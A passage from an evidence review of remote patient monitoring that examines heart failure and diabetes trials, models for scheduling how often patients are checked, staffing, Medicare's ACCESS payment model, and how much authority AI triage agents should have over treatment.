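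The primary outcome was the share of days that patients lost to unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays or to death from any cause. If a patient died, every remaining day of the planned follow-up counted as lost. Monitored patients lost 17.8 days a year on average, compared with 24.2 in usual care. Koehler and colleagues report the ratio as 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.00 and a P value of 0.046, so the result only just counts as statistically significant. (Dividing the two averages gives 0.74, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

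The better-known result, on deaths from any cause, is a secondary outcome. Sixty-one patients died in the monitored group, compared with 89 in usual care, a hazard ratio of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). That is about one fewer death for every 28 patients monitored for a year, a large benefit if it is real.

"Monitoring cuts deaths by 30%" is too confident a summary, though the problems below don't overturn the result. More monitored patients than usual-care patients left the trial early (37, compared with 15), and the main analysis stopped counting deaths 28 days after a patient's last visit. When the researchers followed everyone to day 393, the hazard ratio became 0.74 and the confidence interval (0.54 to 1.02) included 1, the value for no effect. They also left out 25 patients assigned to monitoring who never started it, and usual care had no equivalent group to leave out.

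The benefit came mostly from fewer deaths. Days lost to cardiovascular hospital stays fell by only about two a year, which was not statistically significant, although the fall in days lost to heart failure stays was significant. Quality of life and NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, hardly differed between the groups.

Koehler and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to better drug treatment, through higher doses of the recommended heart failure drugs and timely increases and decreases in diuretics. The centre changed patients' medication 3,546 times, or four to five times per patient. In the weekly AI phone calls described earlier, nurses' reviews led to fewer than one change per patient in a year. The trial can't separate the changes in Berlin by what prompted them. Some presumably followed a warning in the daily data, but others could have come out of a monthly interview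 with a stable patient and would have helped just as much without early detection.

TIM-HF2 also showed that such trials can miss hospital stays, especially in the usual-care group. A clinic that sees a patient every three months is more likely to miss an admission than staff who are in touch with her every day. When the researchers checked their records against those of the patients' health insurers, they found 262 admissions that they had missed, 248 of them in the usual-care group. Without this check, monitoring would have looked worse than it was. Tele-HF relied on medical records and on asking patients and their doctors, so it may have had some of this bias. BEAT-HF is less likely to have it because it used California's statewide hospital records.

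### Did round-the-clock response make the difference?

A common explanation for these results is that Tele-HF and BEAT-HF collected data without responding to it adequately, while TIM-HF2 had doctors available at any hour. Kim and colleagues write in the paper on their triage agent that TIM-HF2 "proved" the value of responsive, structured monitoring and that too much data had overwhelmed the staff in earlier trials. The review *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* also attributes TIM-HF2's success to clinicians who were always present and had an established plan.

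The best test of this explanation is an earlier trial by the same German group, which shows that round-the-clock response isn't enough by itself. According to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a history of the German programme, the first TIM-HF trial (2008 to 2010) also had a centre with heart failure specialists and nurses on duty 24 hours a day. Monitoring did not reduce deaths. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* gives the odds ratio for death as 0.99 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.48) in 710 patients.

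| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2006–2009 | 2011–2013 | 2008–2010 | 2013–2018 |
| Last heart failure admission | Within 30 days | Still in hospital | Within 24 months | Within 12 months |
| Daily data | Weight, symptoms | Weight, symptoms, blood pressure, heart rate | Weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm | As TIM-HF, plus oxygen and self-rated health |
| Who responded | Practice staff on weekdays | Call-centre nurses, daily | Doctors and nurses, 24 hours | Doctors and nurses, 24 hours |
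| Effect on deaths (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.73–1.30) | No significant difference | 0.99 (0.65–1.48) | 0.70 (0.50–0.96) |

TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 differed mainly in their patients. In the first trial, people without major depression who had recently been in hospital with heart failure seemed to do better with monitoring, and Koehler and colleagues designed the second trial around that group. They describe the subgroup analysis as planned in advance, though it is called post hoc in the history. Either way, they were right to test the idea in a new trial, and the result supports it. But a recent admission can't be the whole explanation, because the patients in Tele-HF and BEAT-HF had been in hospital even more recently.

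Chance could also explain why TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 found different effects on deaths. Their intervals overlap a good deal, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Pooling the results gives roughly 20% fewer deaths, with an interval from 38% fewer to 3% more. This calculation is crude because it mixes an odds ratio with a hazard ratio and ignores that TIM-HF2 deliberately enrolled different patients. Still, it suggests that the two trials conflict less than the labels "failure" and "success" imply.

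A trial's result also depends on the outcome it measures. Tele-HF counted patients who died or went back to hospital at least once, while TIM-HF2 counted days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions. If TIM-HF2 had counted patients, it would have found no significant difference, since 35% of the monitored group and 38% of the usual-care group died or had such an admission. To detect a three-point difference reliably, a trial would need about 4,000 patients per group, five times as many as Tele-HF had in each of its groups.

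The average practice in Tele-HF had only about 25 monitored patients, who would have produced about five alerts a day even if all of them had been in the programme at once. Larger practices would have had more, but these numbers don't fit very well with the claim that alerts overwhelmed the staff. Kim and colleagues' complaint that nothing specified what treatment should follow an alert is better supported. The protocol required staff only to contact the patient and document what they did. In BEAT-HF, call-centre nurses would encourage worried patients to contact their own clinicians, notify those clinicians as well, or send the patients to an emergency department.

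Speed probably matters up to a point. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which deaths were lowest when staff intervened within one day of a change in vital signs. Meeting a one-day target doesn't require a doctor on duty overnight, but daily review is not enough on its own, since the BEAT-HF nurses looked at the data every day. Settling the question would take a trial that randomly assigned monitored patients to different hours of cover, and no trial in the table did this. I don't think the evidence supports naming a single cause, but doctors with the authority to change treatment seem a better explanation than night cover.

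 The first TIM-HF trial had specialists too, however, so even that explanation is incomplete.

### Weight as a warning sign

Ong and colleagues suspected a different reason for BEAT-HF's failure. Kim and colleagues quote them as saying that changes in daily weight and symptoms "may not provide adequate warning of impending decompensation" (a sudden worsening of heart failure). If so, the programme failed because its warnings came too late or not at all, and a faster response would not have changed the result.

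Research on weight gives this some support. *Influential Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients* (Senarath, Fernie and Roshan Fekr, 2021) reviewed 66 papers and found contradictory results. In one study, all 134 patients gained weight gradually, beginning about 30 days before they went into hospital. In another, only 20% of patients had a significant gain. Healthy adults' weight also varies by 0.5% to 1.5% from day to day, or 0.4 to 1.2 kg for an 80 kg person. The American one-day limit of 0.9 kg falls within that range.

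Better analysis of readings from the same scale can detect more heart failure events, though it cannot detect fluid before it accumulates. In one study in the review, a method based on seven-day averages detected 82% of events, while a rule based on a gain of 2 kg in two to three days detected 21%. The trend rule in the simulated caseloads described earlier detected only 33%, so 82% may be optimistic.

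Sensors inside the body can give an earlier warning. Senarath and colleagues describe CHAMPION, a randomised trial in which readmissions for heart failure were 33% lower in the group whose doctors used daily readings from a pressure sensor in the lung artery. This is good evidence that earlier detection can help when the measurement changes early and doctors have a treatment to adjust. But an earlier signal doesn't guarantee a benefit. Electrical resistance across the chest often predicts trouble better than weight does, yet some of the studies in Senarath and colleagues' review found that monitoring it did not reduce heart failure admissions.

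TIM-HF2 complicates the case against monitoring weight, because its patients also weighed themselves every morning. Either the other measurements made up for weight's limits as a warning sign, or the benefit didn't depend much on early warnings.

### Heart failure results from 2026

HF-TRACK, a randomised trial in the UK, tested a home device that measures the volume of a patient's legs without the patient having to do anything, which avoids the problem of people who stop weighing themselves. Of 186 patients, 95 started with the device and 91 without it. There were 9 heart failure events with monitoring and 19 without (hazard ratio 0.47). The cardiologist who presented the results discusses them in *Heartfelt Edema Monitor Improves HF Outcomes, May Provide Durable Benefit* (Cleland, 2026).

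That would be a very large effect, but it is based on 28 events, and its P value of 0.052 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The article also describes the difference in time to a first event as significant, although its P value was 0.12. Events became less frequent in both groups over time. Cleland suggests that the device's benefit may last about 30 days, but patients recently in hospital also tend to become more stable without any device. A larger trial seems well worth running.

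TIME-HF, a nurse-led programme in India that also used mobile technology, improved heart failure outcomes, according to a news item from the American College of Cardiology (ACC, *TIME-HF*, 2026). As in TIM-HF2, patients received the clinicians' care and the technology together, so the result is better evidence for the combination than for monitoring alone.

HerzMobil, a programme in the Austrian region of Styria, is much larger but had no control group. Patients who had just left hospital sent their weight, blood pressure and heart rate every day, along with notes on their medicines and how they felt. A network of nurses and doctors reviewed the data. Healthcare in Europe's *Heart failure* (2026) reports that the average score on a 100-point heart failure questionnaire rose from 62.6 to 76.9 in three months.

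A gain of 14 points is big enough for patients to notice, but they filled in the first questionnaire soon after an acute episode, when most people still have some recovering to do. Patients also completed 183 fewer questionnaires at three months than at the start, and the missing ones may have belonged to sicker patients. In TIM-HF2, which used a different questionnaire, quality of life also improved in the usual-care group, by about 2 points compared with about 3 in the monitored group.

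### Diabetes

Blood sugar is a much better guide to diabetes than weight is to heart failure. If weak measurements were the main obstacle to remote monitoring, it should help patients with diabetes more than those with heart failure.

*Expanding Technology-Enabled, Nurse-Delivered Chronic Disease Care* (Crowley, Lewinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in people with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes whose A1C had stayed at 8% or above for at least six months. Both groups had mobile monitoring, and one also had regular contact with nurses, who helped them manage the disease and their drugs. After 12 months, average A1C had fallen by 0.7 percentage points with self-monitoring alone and by 1.1 points with the nurses' help. The confidence interval for the 0.4-point difference ran from 1.0 points in favour of the nurses to 0.3 points against them.

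This trial tested whether adding a clinical response to monitoring brings any benefit, which makes it relevant to the argument about TIM-HF2. It can't show whether monitoring itself works, because every patient was monitored. The answer is uncertain, partly because patients received less of the programme than planned. They had a median of 9 contacts, but the researchers had set 12 as the minimum for delivering the programme properly.

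Brown, Karki and Garla (2026), in *Clinical Outcomes of Multidisciplinary Remote Patient Monitoring*, compared monitoring with usual care using past records, without randomising patients. In their programme in Mississippi, nurses checked glucose readings daily and pharmacists adjusted the drugs. Average A1C fell by 1.97 points in 95 monitored patients and by 1.71 points in 95 similar patients in usual care. The estimated difference was 0.27 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 1 point to a disadvantage of about half a point.

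Without the comparison group, the programme would have looked very successful. A1C fell by an average of 1.25 points even among the 51 patients who left before their first scheduled review with a clinician. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, since patients joined when their blood sugar was very high. The 19 patients who completed the programme improved by 3.41 points, but completing it required reaching the glucose target, so their results were bound to be good.

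After adjusting for time, the rates of emergency visits and hospital stays were almost identical in monitored patients and those in usual care. The unadjusted figures are also misleading here. About 14% of the monitored patients had an emergency visit or a hospital stay, compared with 24% of the others, but the researchers counted these events over a full year in usual care and only during enrolment in the programme, which lasted about seven months on average.

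Smaller benefits may well be real. ReachMD's *Telemedicine for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes an analysis of 58 randomised trials in which telemedicine lowered A1C by an average of 0.38 points more than usual care. Crowley and Brown both reported results close to that average, but neither study was precise enough to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. Results varied across the 58 trials far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to what any one programme will achieve.

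Some of the variation may come from what happens after the measurement. ACP (2025), a newsletter from the American College of Physicians, summarises a trial of home telemonitoring in African American adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. Their A1C improved slightly more than with usual care at three months, but the difference was not significant by 12 months, and the investigators recommended that the programme also include medication changes. In *A randomized trial comparing supplemental video care and asynchronous remote monitoring*, young people with type 1 diabetes did no better with remote monitoring than with usual care. Extra video appointments lowered A1C by about 1 point compared with usual care, just short of statistical significance. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they fit the idea that talking with a clinician helps patients more than having a clinician only read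 their data.

The clearest success in diabetes did not depend on alerting clinicians. *CGMs improve glucose control in adults with diabetes not on insulin* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a 26-week randomised trial in 283 adults with type 2 diabetes. One group wore continuous glucose sensors and the other used finger-prick tests, and both had regular appointments and advice on diet and exercise. *CGM lowered blood sugar in type 2 diabetes without insulin* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that A1C fell by 0.9 points more with the sensors, and that wearers spent about five more hours a day in the target glucose range. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, funded the trial.

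A likely reason is that the wearer sees the effect of a meal while she still remembers what she ate, and can choose differently next time. The warning is accurate and prompt, and it goes straight to the person who can act on it. Joan can't respond this way, because she can't see the pressure in her heart and needs a doctor to change her dose. These diabetes results also concern blood sugar, an intermediate measure, rather than heart attacks or kidney disease.

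### When monitoring may do harm

Senarath and colleagues mention a randomised trial in people with implanted heart devices. Among patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that does not stop by itself, those whose clinicians received weekly remote alerts had a higher risk of cardiovascular admission and of death from any cause than those in usual care.

A result confined to one type of patient can easily be due to chance, particularly when researchers examine several types, but monitoring could plausibly cause harm. A heart that is always out of rhythm may keep producing abnormal signals, and a clinician may feel pressed to act on each one. Giving extra diuretic to a patient who has no excess fluid can cause dehydration and kidney damage. The larger trials found no clear sign of such harm, although the first TIM-HF trial can't rule it out. Its odds ratio for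 hospital admission for any reason was 1.17, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.57.

Monitoring also leads staff to send some patients to hospital. In TIM-HF2, staff at the monitoring centre initiated 70 unplanned admissions and 30 emergency department visits. Koehler and colleagues suspect that these admissions prevented longer stays later, and the monitored group had fewer admissions in total, but they have not yet studied what happened in those cases.

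Monitoring may make patients feel safer than they are. Tele-HF told patients to contact their clinicians directly about urgent symptoms, because its investigators worried that patients would wait for the system to raise the alarm instead of calling for help. The trial reported no adverse events. The risk could be greater with an agent that talks fluently and remembers patients, because they may reasonably assume that somebody is listening.

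The benefits of monitoring may also end when it stops. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* notes that TIM-HF2's advantage was no longer detectable a year after the programme stopped. The sekTOR-HF programme lasted 12 months and did not reduce deaths over 33 months. Among patients who died, those in the intervention group died nine months earlier on average than those in the control group, possibly because they were sicker at the start.

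### What the trials mean for AI agents

None of the programmes in this section was designed to test an AI agent. Tele-HF used a telephone system with fixed questions, TIM-HF2 used software that followed preset rules, and people made the clinical decisions. The closest randomised trials, both described earlier, are the Sydney trial of automated calls, which ended early, and the Twin Health trial, whose service included human clinicians. The study of weekly AI calls to heart failure patients was not randomised.

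The Sentinel study measured no patient outcomes, but Kim and colleagues argue that the agent addresses the core weakness of the failed trials and offers an affordable path towards what TIM-HF2 achieved. For the first claim, they assume that the earlier trials failed because of poor filtering, but late warnings, patients who stopped taking part and weak treatment are at least as plausible as causes.

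In the second half, triage is treated as the main component of TIM-HF2. Doctors and nurses at the Berlin centre reviewed patients' cases 38,694 times, and an agent might take over much of that work. They also held 9,189 monthly interviews, some of which an agent could perhaps conduct. But the 3,546 medication changes required someone authorised to prescribe, and if Koehler and colleagues are right about why their patients lived longer, those changes accounted for much of the benefit.

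## How closely to watch each patient, and who responds

Staff at the Berlin centre reviewed each monitored patient's case about 50 times a year. Few clinics could do that for everyone with a chronic illness, and many patients would gain little from it. A clinic therefore has to decide how often to check each patient and adjust the schedule when the patient gets better or worse.

### Visit frequency in type 2 diabetes

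Studies of diabetes provide some direct evidence on how closely to watch patients. *Optimizing the frequency of physician encounters in follow-up care* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of how often people with type 2 diabetes saw a physician, of which only two were randomised trials.

A Dutch trial followed people whose blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol were already on target without insulin. After 18 months, 69.8% of those seen every six months still met all three targets, compared with 69.5% of those seen every three months. Xu and colleagues conclude that less frequent visits work equally well for such patients, which is slightly too strong. They counted two schedules as equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 percentage points of zero. Blood sugar and cholesterol met that standard, but the interval for all three targets together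 ran from 6.2 points worse to 6.7 points better. The trial also randomised only people who didn't mind how often they came. Six-monthly visits saved an average of €387 per patient, all in indirect costs, while direct costs were €66 higher.

More visits seem to help people whose diabetes is poorly controlled. In a Chinese trial of 155 such patients, average A1C fell from 8.1% to 5.0% with monthly follow-up and from 8.7% to 6.3% with quarterly follow-up. An average of 5.0% is normal for people without diabetes, so this result looks implausibly good. In American records of 26,496 patients, doubling the time between visits was associated with a 35% longer median time to the A1C target for those not on insulin, and an 87% longer time to the blood pressure target.

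Part of that association is automatic, because a patient counts as controlled only once a measurement shows it. If her blood pressure becomes normal the day after a visit, a clinic that sees her monthly records this four weeks later, and one that sees her quarterly records it three months later. Most of the studies were also short, and they measured blood sugar and blood pressure, not heart attacks or kidney failure. Still, it makes sense to see patients often while their treatment is changing and less often once it works. A physician can change a prescription during a visit, so extra home readings alone may not bring the same benefit.

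### When to switch to closer monitoring

Chandak, Thapa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Remote Patient Monitoring with Multidimensional Health States*, turn the same idea into a calculation. One of their examples works as follows:

1. The patient has two health scores, each from 0 (worst) to 6 (best).
2. In each period, the service chooses ordinary monitoring, which costs nothing, or intensive monitoring, which costs 1 unit because it intrudes on her life.
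3. One score then moves up or down by a point. The chance that it moves up is 15% under ordinary monitoring and 40% under intensive monitoring.
4. If the two scores add up to 2 or less, the patient is in a critical state. She needs emergency care, the service ends and the cost is 35 units.
5. Each period of delay reduces the weight of a future cost by 10%, so postponing a crisis has value.

V is the lowest expected total cost from a given state onward. For each of the two kinds of monitoring, the expected total is its cost now plus 0.9 times the expected V of the next state, and V is the smaller of the two totals. A computer starts with a guess for the V of every state and recalculates these values until they stop changing.

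Intensive monitoring raises the chance of improvement by 25 percentage points, so it is worth 1 unit when 0.9 × 0.25 × (V one point lower − V one point higher) exceeds 1, which means the two values of V must differ by more than about 4.4. This difference is large near the critical states and shrinks as health improves. The switching curve is the boundary where the better choice changes, and a patient who falls below it moves to intensive monitoring.

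In this example, Chandak and colleagues set the boundary for intensive monitoring at a total score of 5. A direct calculation with the same numbers suggests that a patient with two scores of 3 should also get intensive monitoring. But the two choices differ in expected cost by less than 1%, so a clinic that sets the boundary slightly wrong would lose little.

The shape of the curve depends on what makes a state dangerous. Severe low blood sugar is an emergency even if glucose is otherwise well controlled, so one very bad score should be enough to trigger closer monitoring. In heart disease, a faster resting pulse, less activity and some weight gain may be alarming only in combination, so the total score matters more than any single one.

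Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for real patients. The model assumes that the service knows the patient's true health in every period, whichever type of monitoring it chooses, so it leaves out the usual reason for monitoring more closely, which is to find deterioration sooner. Intensive monitoring is worthwhile in the model only because the researchers assume that it makes patients more likely to improve, and the two large American heart failure trials found no such benefit. The chances of getting better or worse also depend only on today's scores and the type of monitoring, although someone who left hospital yesterday is at greater risk than someone who has had the same scores for a year. Estimating those chances for a real clinic would take a pilot study, and the estimates would become outdated as devices and treatments changed. With ten measurements instead of two, the model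 would have about 282 million states to calculate.

de Saporta, Thierry d'Argenlieu and colleagues (2024), in *Medical follow-up optimization*, drop the assumption that the clinic sees the patient's true condition. Their model is based on data from people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the physician sees only a noisy blood marker at each visit. An algorithm simulates many possible futures that fit the readings so far, then picks a treatment and a next visit in 15, 30 or 60 days. It weighs the burden of visits and unnecessary treatment against high marker levels and death. Choosing the treatment and the visit together is sensible, because a new drug is a good reason to look again soon. But someone has to decide how many hospital visits are as bad as a month of side effects, and patients will disagree.

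### Measuring less while nothing suggests change

CUSUM, the running total described earlier, can also determine when to take the next reading. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposes a version called DE-CuSum, in which the total may fall below zero. While it is negative, the patient takes no readings and the total rises by a fixed amount each day. Readings resume when the total reaches zero.

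The man's usual systolic pressure is 130 mmHg, and his chart is set to detect a rise of 5. For him to measure on about a quarter of days, the daily increase in the total should be about 0.17. If the total is at zero, a reading of 126 lowers it to −1.3 and he can skip eight days, whereas after a reading of 131 he can skip only two.

In simulations, taking half the readings added little delay, while taking a quarter added about six days if each period is a day. Skipping readings at random did considerably worse. The method needs a limit on how far the total can fall. Without one, a reading of 90 from a loose cuff would let the man go 51 days without measuring.

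A clinic may also have a choice of measurements. The algorithm in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) starts with the more informative and expensive test and switches to a cheaper one when the total falls below zero. It returns to the better test when the total recovers or after a set number of cheap tests. For Joan, the cheap test could be an automated question about sleep and the better one a nurse's call. The average detection delay stays within a fixed amount of the delay from using the better test every time.

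This requires knowing how readings change when a patient gets worse, which clinics rarely do. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) therefore design their method for the hardest-to-detect change within an assumed range, and allow periods with no test. Planning for the worst case can change which test is better, since a test that usually works well may be nearly useless for detecting subtle changes.

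All these methods share CUSUM's problems with seasons, colds and readings that depend on one another. They also assume that every test can detect the change, which Joan's scale could not, and that the change lasts until somebody finds it. A short flare-up of lung disease could start and end while the patient was skipping readings. An agent that isn't asking questions also can't notice that a patient has stopped answering. Skipping days may not be worth the trouble for an easy daily habit such as stepping on a scale, but it makes more sense for blood tests and nurses' calls.

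### Daily, weekly or quarterly contact

A simpler calculation can give a starting schedule. Suppose a patient deteriorates n times a year, and each day of delay in detecting a deterioration is as bad as the burden of h contacts. With a contact every T days, the average delay is T/2 days, so the total yearly burden, measured in contacts, is 365/T + n × h × T/2. This is lowest when T is the square root of 730/(n × h).

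Joan has just come home from hospital. Peter has diabetes, his blood sugar is above target, and his drugs changed last month. Maria's blood pressure has been well below target for a year. The numbers for all three are invented.

| Patient | Deteriorations per year (n) | Harm per day of delay (h) | Cost, daily contact | Cost, weekly contact | Cost, quarterly contact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
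| Joan | 2 | 200 | 565 | 1,452 | 18,204 |
| Peter | 1 | 10 | 370 | 87 | 459 |
| Maria | 0.1 | 1 | 365 | 52 | 9 |

The ideal intervals are 1.4 days for Joan, 8.5 for Peter and 85 for Maria, so daily, weekly and quarterly contact suit them well. The estimates of harm can be rough, because quadrupling h only halves the interval. False alarms make each contact more expensive. If one contact in ten causes a false alarm that costs as much as ten contacts, the average cost of a contact doubles and Joan's ideal interval grows to 1.9 days.

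The formula treats every day of delay as equally harmful, but for Joan, the last few days before she needs an ambulance matter far more than the first few. This is another reason to keep her interval short. Peter can move to a longer interval once he reaches his targets. Maria doesn't need a blood pressure test at every contact, since stable patients like her can often wait a year between tests. To avoid changing a patient's schedule after every odd reading, a clinic can require stronger evidence to reduce contact than to increase it.

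### Night cover and staff time

An agent can detect a problem at 2 a.m., but someone has to be on duty to act on it. Nurses who work from nine to five on weekdays cover 24% of the week, and an alert that arrives as they leave on Friday waits 64 hours. A programme staffed only in office hours therefore can't guarantee the 60-minute response needed for Sentinel's emergencies. The office is closed for about three quarters of the week, but the share of alerts that arrive in those hours may be far lower because many home readings come in the morning. Some symptoms, such as breathlessness when lying flat, still occur mainly at night.

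A clinic can pay for an on-call clinician who is allowed to change treatment, or for a call centre that can only advise patients or send them to hospital. It can also let the agent tell patients to call an ambulance. Clinicians agreed with only 41% of Sentinel's emergency labels, so letting the agent do this could send many people to hospital when they could have waited for a phone call.

Staff time also limits how many patients a clinic can watch. Nurses in the pilot of weekly AI calls spent 2.4 minutes per patient per week. At that rate, a nurse with 30 hours a week for monitoring could follow 750 people. The Berlin centre carried out 50 reviews and 12 interviews per patient per year. If a review takes 5 minutes and an interview 15, that adds up to about 430 minutes a year, and the same nurse could follow only about 220 patients. These two times are guesses, but the Berlin programme, which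 has the best evidence on survival, probably needed several times as much staff time per patient.

Filling every minute of a nurse's day is a mistake because alerts wait much longer when she has little spare time. If alerts arrive at random and take 10 minutes each on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time and more than three hours when she is busy 95% of the time. Enrolling 19% more patients would be enough to take her from 80% to 95%. The right interval for Joan therefore depends partly on how many other patients the clinic has put on daily contact.

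### Medicare's ACCESS model

The staff a programme can afford depend on how it gets paid. Medicare has usually paid for monitoring by activity, such as supplying a device or collecting a set number of days of readings. On 5 July 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a voluntary ten-year test of paying for results, called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). It covers high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease, chronic pain, depression and several other conditions. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that heart failure and COPD will follow in spring 2027, so Joan can't join for those yet.

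CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets a maximum of $420 for the first year of care for a patient with diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease, and $210 for a later year. Medicare pays 80% and the patient pays 20%, which the organisation may waive. CMS withholds half of Medicare's share until the year is over. To earn the full amount, an organisation needs at least 50% of its patients to finish the year and meet every required target. For someone with diabetes, these include a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg or 15 mmHg lower than at the start, and an A1C below 7.5% or 1 point lower. In an example from the actuarial firm Milliman, an organisation with 30% of patients succeeding gets 30/50, or 60%, of the full amount. CMS can't cut the payment by more than half.

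In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, Sutton and Shiff (2025), writing from inside CMS, argue that payment by activity can limit innovation and raise costs, while payment for results lets clinicians choose whatever works. Under payment for results, an organisation no longer earns more by collecting readings that nobody uses, and it has a reason to keep in touch with patients because those who drop out count as failures. The higher payment in the first year fits the diabetes evidence that people need more attention while their disease is poorly controlled.

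Paying for results also distorts incentives. Once half of its patients have met their targets, an organisation earns nothing extra when another patient does, although CMS plans to publish each organisation's results and raise the threshold in later years. If a patient can't meet one of her targets, the organisation earns nothing for helping her meet the others, whereas payment by activity would at least cover the work of looking after her.

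Random variation in readings can also produce apparent successes. CMS accepts final results from about day 275 to day 425, and a later rise doesn't cancel a success already reported. Suppose a man's true blood pressure stays at 135 mmHg and his readings vary with a standard deviation of 5. Each reading has a 16% chance of being below 130, so five monthly readings give him a 58% chance of at least one "success". CMS collects quarterly readings for auditing, which may expose some of these false successes.

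These targets reward long-term control rather than early detection of a crisis. Organisations have to report blood pressure and weight to CMS only about once a quarter, so a programme could earn full payment without monitoring anyone daily. It is not yet clear what CMS will reward in heart failure, where a delay of a few days can matter a great deal.

The amounts are small enough to influence how organisations provide care. If a nurse costs $60 an hour, the 2.4 minutes a week in the AI calling pilot would cost about $125 a year, and having Sentinel assess one reading a day would add $124. The total of $249 is less than $420 but more than the $210 that an organisation receives if few patients reach their targets. Care on the Berlin pattern would cost about $430 in nurses' time, before paying any doctors.

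Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that the digital health companies Omada and Hinge chose not to apply to the model. Omada's president said the payments did not cover the cost of good care. The first 150 participants included the device maker Withings and the AI doctor company Doctronic. Ashul Govil, medical director of Story Health, said that most of the 150 had never delivered care or shown results for patients. There were nearly 200 participants by July, according to O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*, and CMS will start publishing their results in winter 2028.

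### Should an agent change treatment itself?

Brandon Ballinger, co-founder of the heart health company Empirical Health, said the low payment rates force companies to use software as well as staff, but that clinicians must oversee the software. Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer, told Fierce Healthcare that AI agents could speak to almost every patient with uncontrolled blood pressure, whereas programmes once had to limit such attention to patients at high risk.

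In a closed loop, the agent would go further and change the dose without waiting for a clinician. The best argument for this is that monitoring alone doesn't shorten the wait for a new dose, which was 60 days in the earlier blood pressure example however often the patient measured. An agent following an agreed protocol could remove most of that wait, including at night and at weekends. In diabetes, automated pumps already adjust insulin every few minutes using a glucose sensor. They work with a fast, fairly accurate signal, small doses and fixed safety limits.

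Mistakes are more dangerous with most other treatments. A diuretic can harm the kidneys before a weight reading reveals the problem, and changing a blood pressure dose after every reading can make a stable pressure unstable. The false alerts in the earlier example, about 140 a day for 1,000 patients, would lead to unnecessary treatment because no nurse would ask Joan whether she was wearing a coat. A software flaw could also affect every patient at once, rather than only the patients of one doctor with a bad habit.

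A clinician's approval is a weak safeguard if she has 158 proposals to review in one morning. It would be better to match the agent's authority to the risk. The agent could repeat a measurement or bring an appointment forward by itself, but prepare dose changes for a clinician to approve. Later, once a trial has compared this with prompt human decisions, it could make small dose changes by itself within a range that a physician has set for that patient. For now, there is too little evidence for automatic treatment adjustment outside insulin treatment to justify removing the clinician.

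US regulation also treats advice to clinicians differently from advice to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Act doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images or signals such as an ECG. A program that summarises Joan's record for a nurse might be exempt, but one that tells Joan to double her diuretic would not be.

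CMS requires organisations in ACCESS either to comply with FDA rules or to fall under "enforcement discretion", meaning the FDA chooses not to enforce certain requirements. Taking part in ACCESS therefore does not prove that the FDA has checked how accurately a company's agent detects deterioration.

### Unread alerts

Every organisation in ACCESS must name a physician as clinical director to oversee the quality of care. The director is answerable for the programme as a whole, but someone must also be assigned to respond to each alert when it arrives. The alert fatigue studies described earlier suggest that staff are more likely to overlook an alert sent to a whole team, but they don't show whom a court would hold responsible for it.

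ACCESS adds another handover. O'Reilly explains that organisations must update the patient's regular doctor when care begins, after a clinical escalation and when the care period ends. They can send the update by secure message or electronic fax. A doctor who reviews an update and takes a related step, such as changing a drug, can bill $30, up to three times a year for each group of conditions. If the opening and closing updates use two of those payments, only one is left for escalations, even if the patient has several.

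This part of ACCESS still pays for activity. NCPA, a pharmacists' association, tells members in its notice *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) that "just three patient engagements a year could earn you $100 per patient". Paying for a review makes someone more likely to read the message, but the monitoring organisation and the regular doctor could still each assume that the other is dealing with it. A safer system would assign every alert to a named person on duty, record when she opens it, and pass it to someone else if she doesn't respond in time.

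### Do patients wait because they think someone is watching?

Suppose unmonitored patients phone the clinic four days after their symptoms begin. With monitoring, an agent detects 80% of deteriorations after one day, but the patients in the other 20% assume they are fine because they got no alert, and wait ten days to phone. The average delay falls from 4 days to 2.8, so the programme looks successful even though one patient in five gets help six days later than they would have without it.

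There is little direct evidence on whether monitored patients wait for a call instead of calling when their symptoms worsen. Tele-HF reported no adverse events, although its investigators had worried about this. In the Spanish COPD study, patients who recorded their symptoms in an app left about as many flare-ups unreported as patients in other studies, so keeping the diary didn't obviously discourage them from calling. But their own doctors couldn't see the entries, and patients who knew that had no reason to wait for a call.

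A trial could answer the question by recording the time from first symptom to first call for help in both groups and reporting it separately for the deteriorations that the agent missed. Meanwhile, an agent should tell patients when staff read their answers, so that Joan knows on Friday evening that nobody will look at her weight until Monday. It should also tell them which symptoms mean they should call for help without waiting for a reply.
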